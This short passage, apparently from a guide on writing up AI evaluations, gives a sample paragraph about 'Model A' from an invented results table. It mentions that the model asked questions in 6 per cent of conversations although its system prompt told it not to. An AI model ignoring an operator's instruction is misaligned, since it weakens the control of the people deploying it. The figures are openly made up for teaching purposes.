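Most of this fits in a short paragraph. For Model A in the invented table, it might begin: "Testers with no legal training opened every topic. The system prompt told the model not to ask questions, but it asked a question in 6 per cent of conversations. Testers judged 80 per cent of conversations successful, while a housing lawyer who saw only the testers' plans and leases judged 56 per cent successful."
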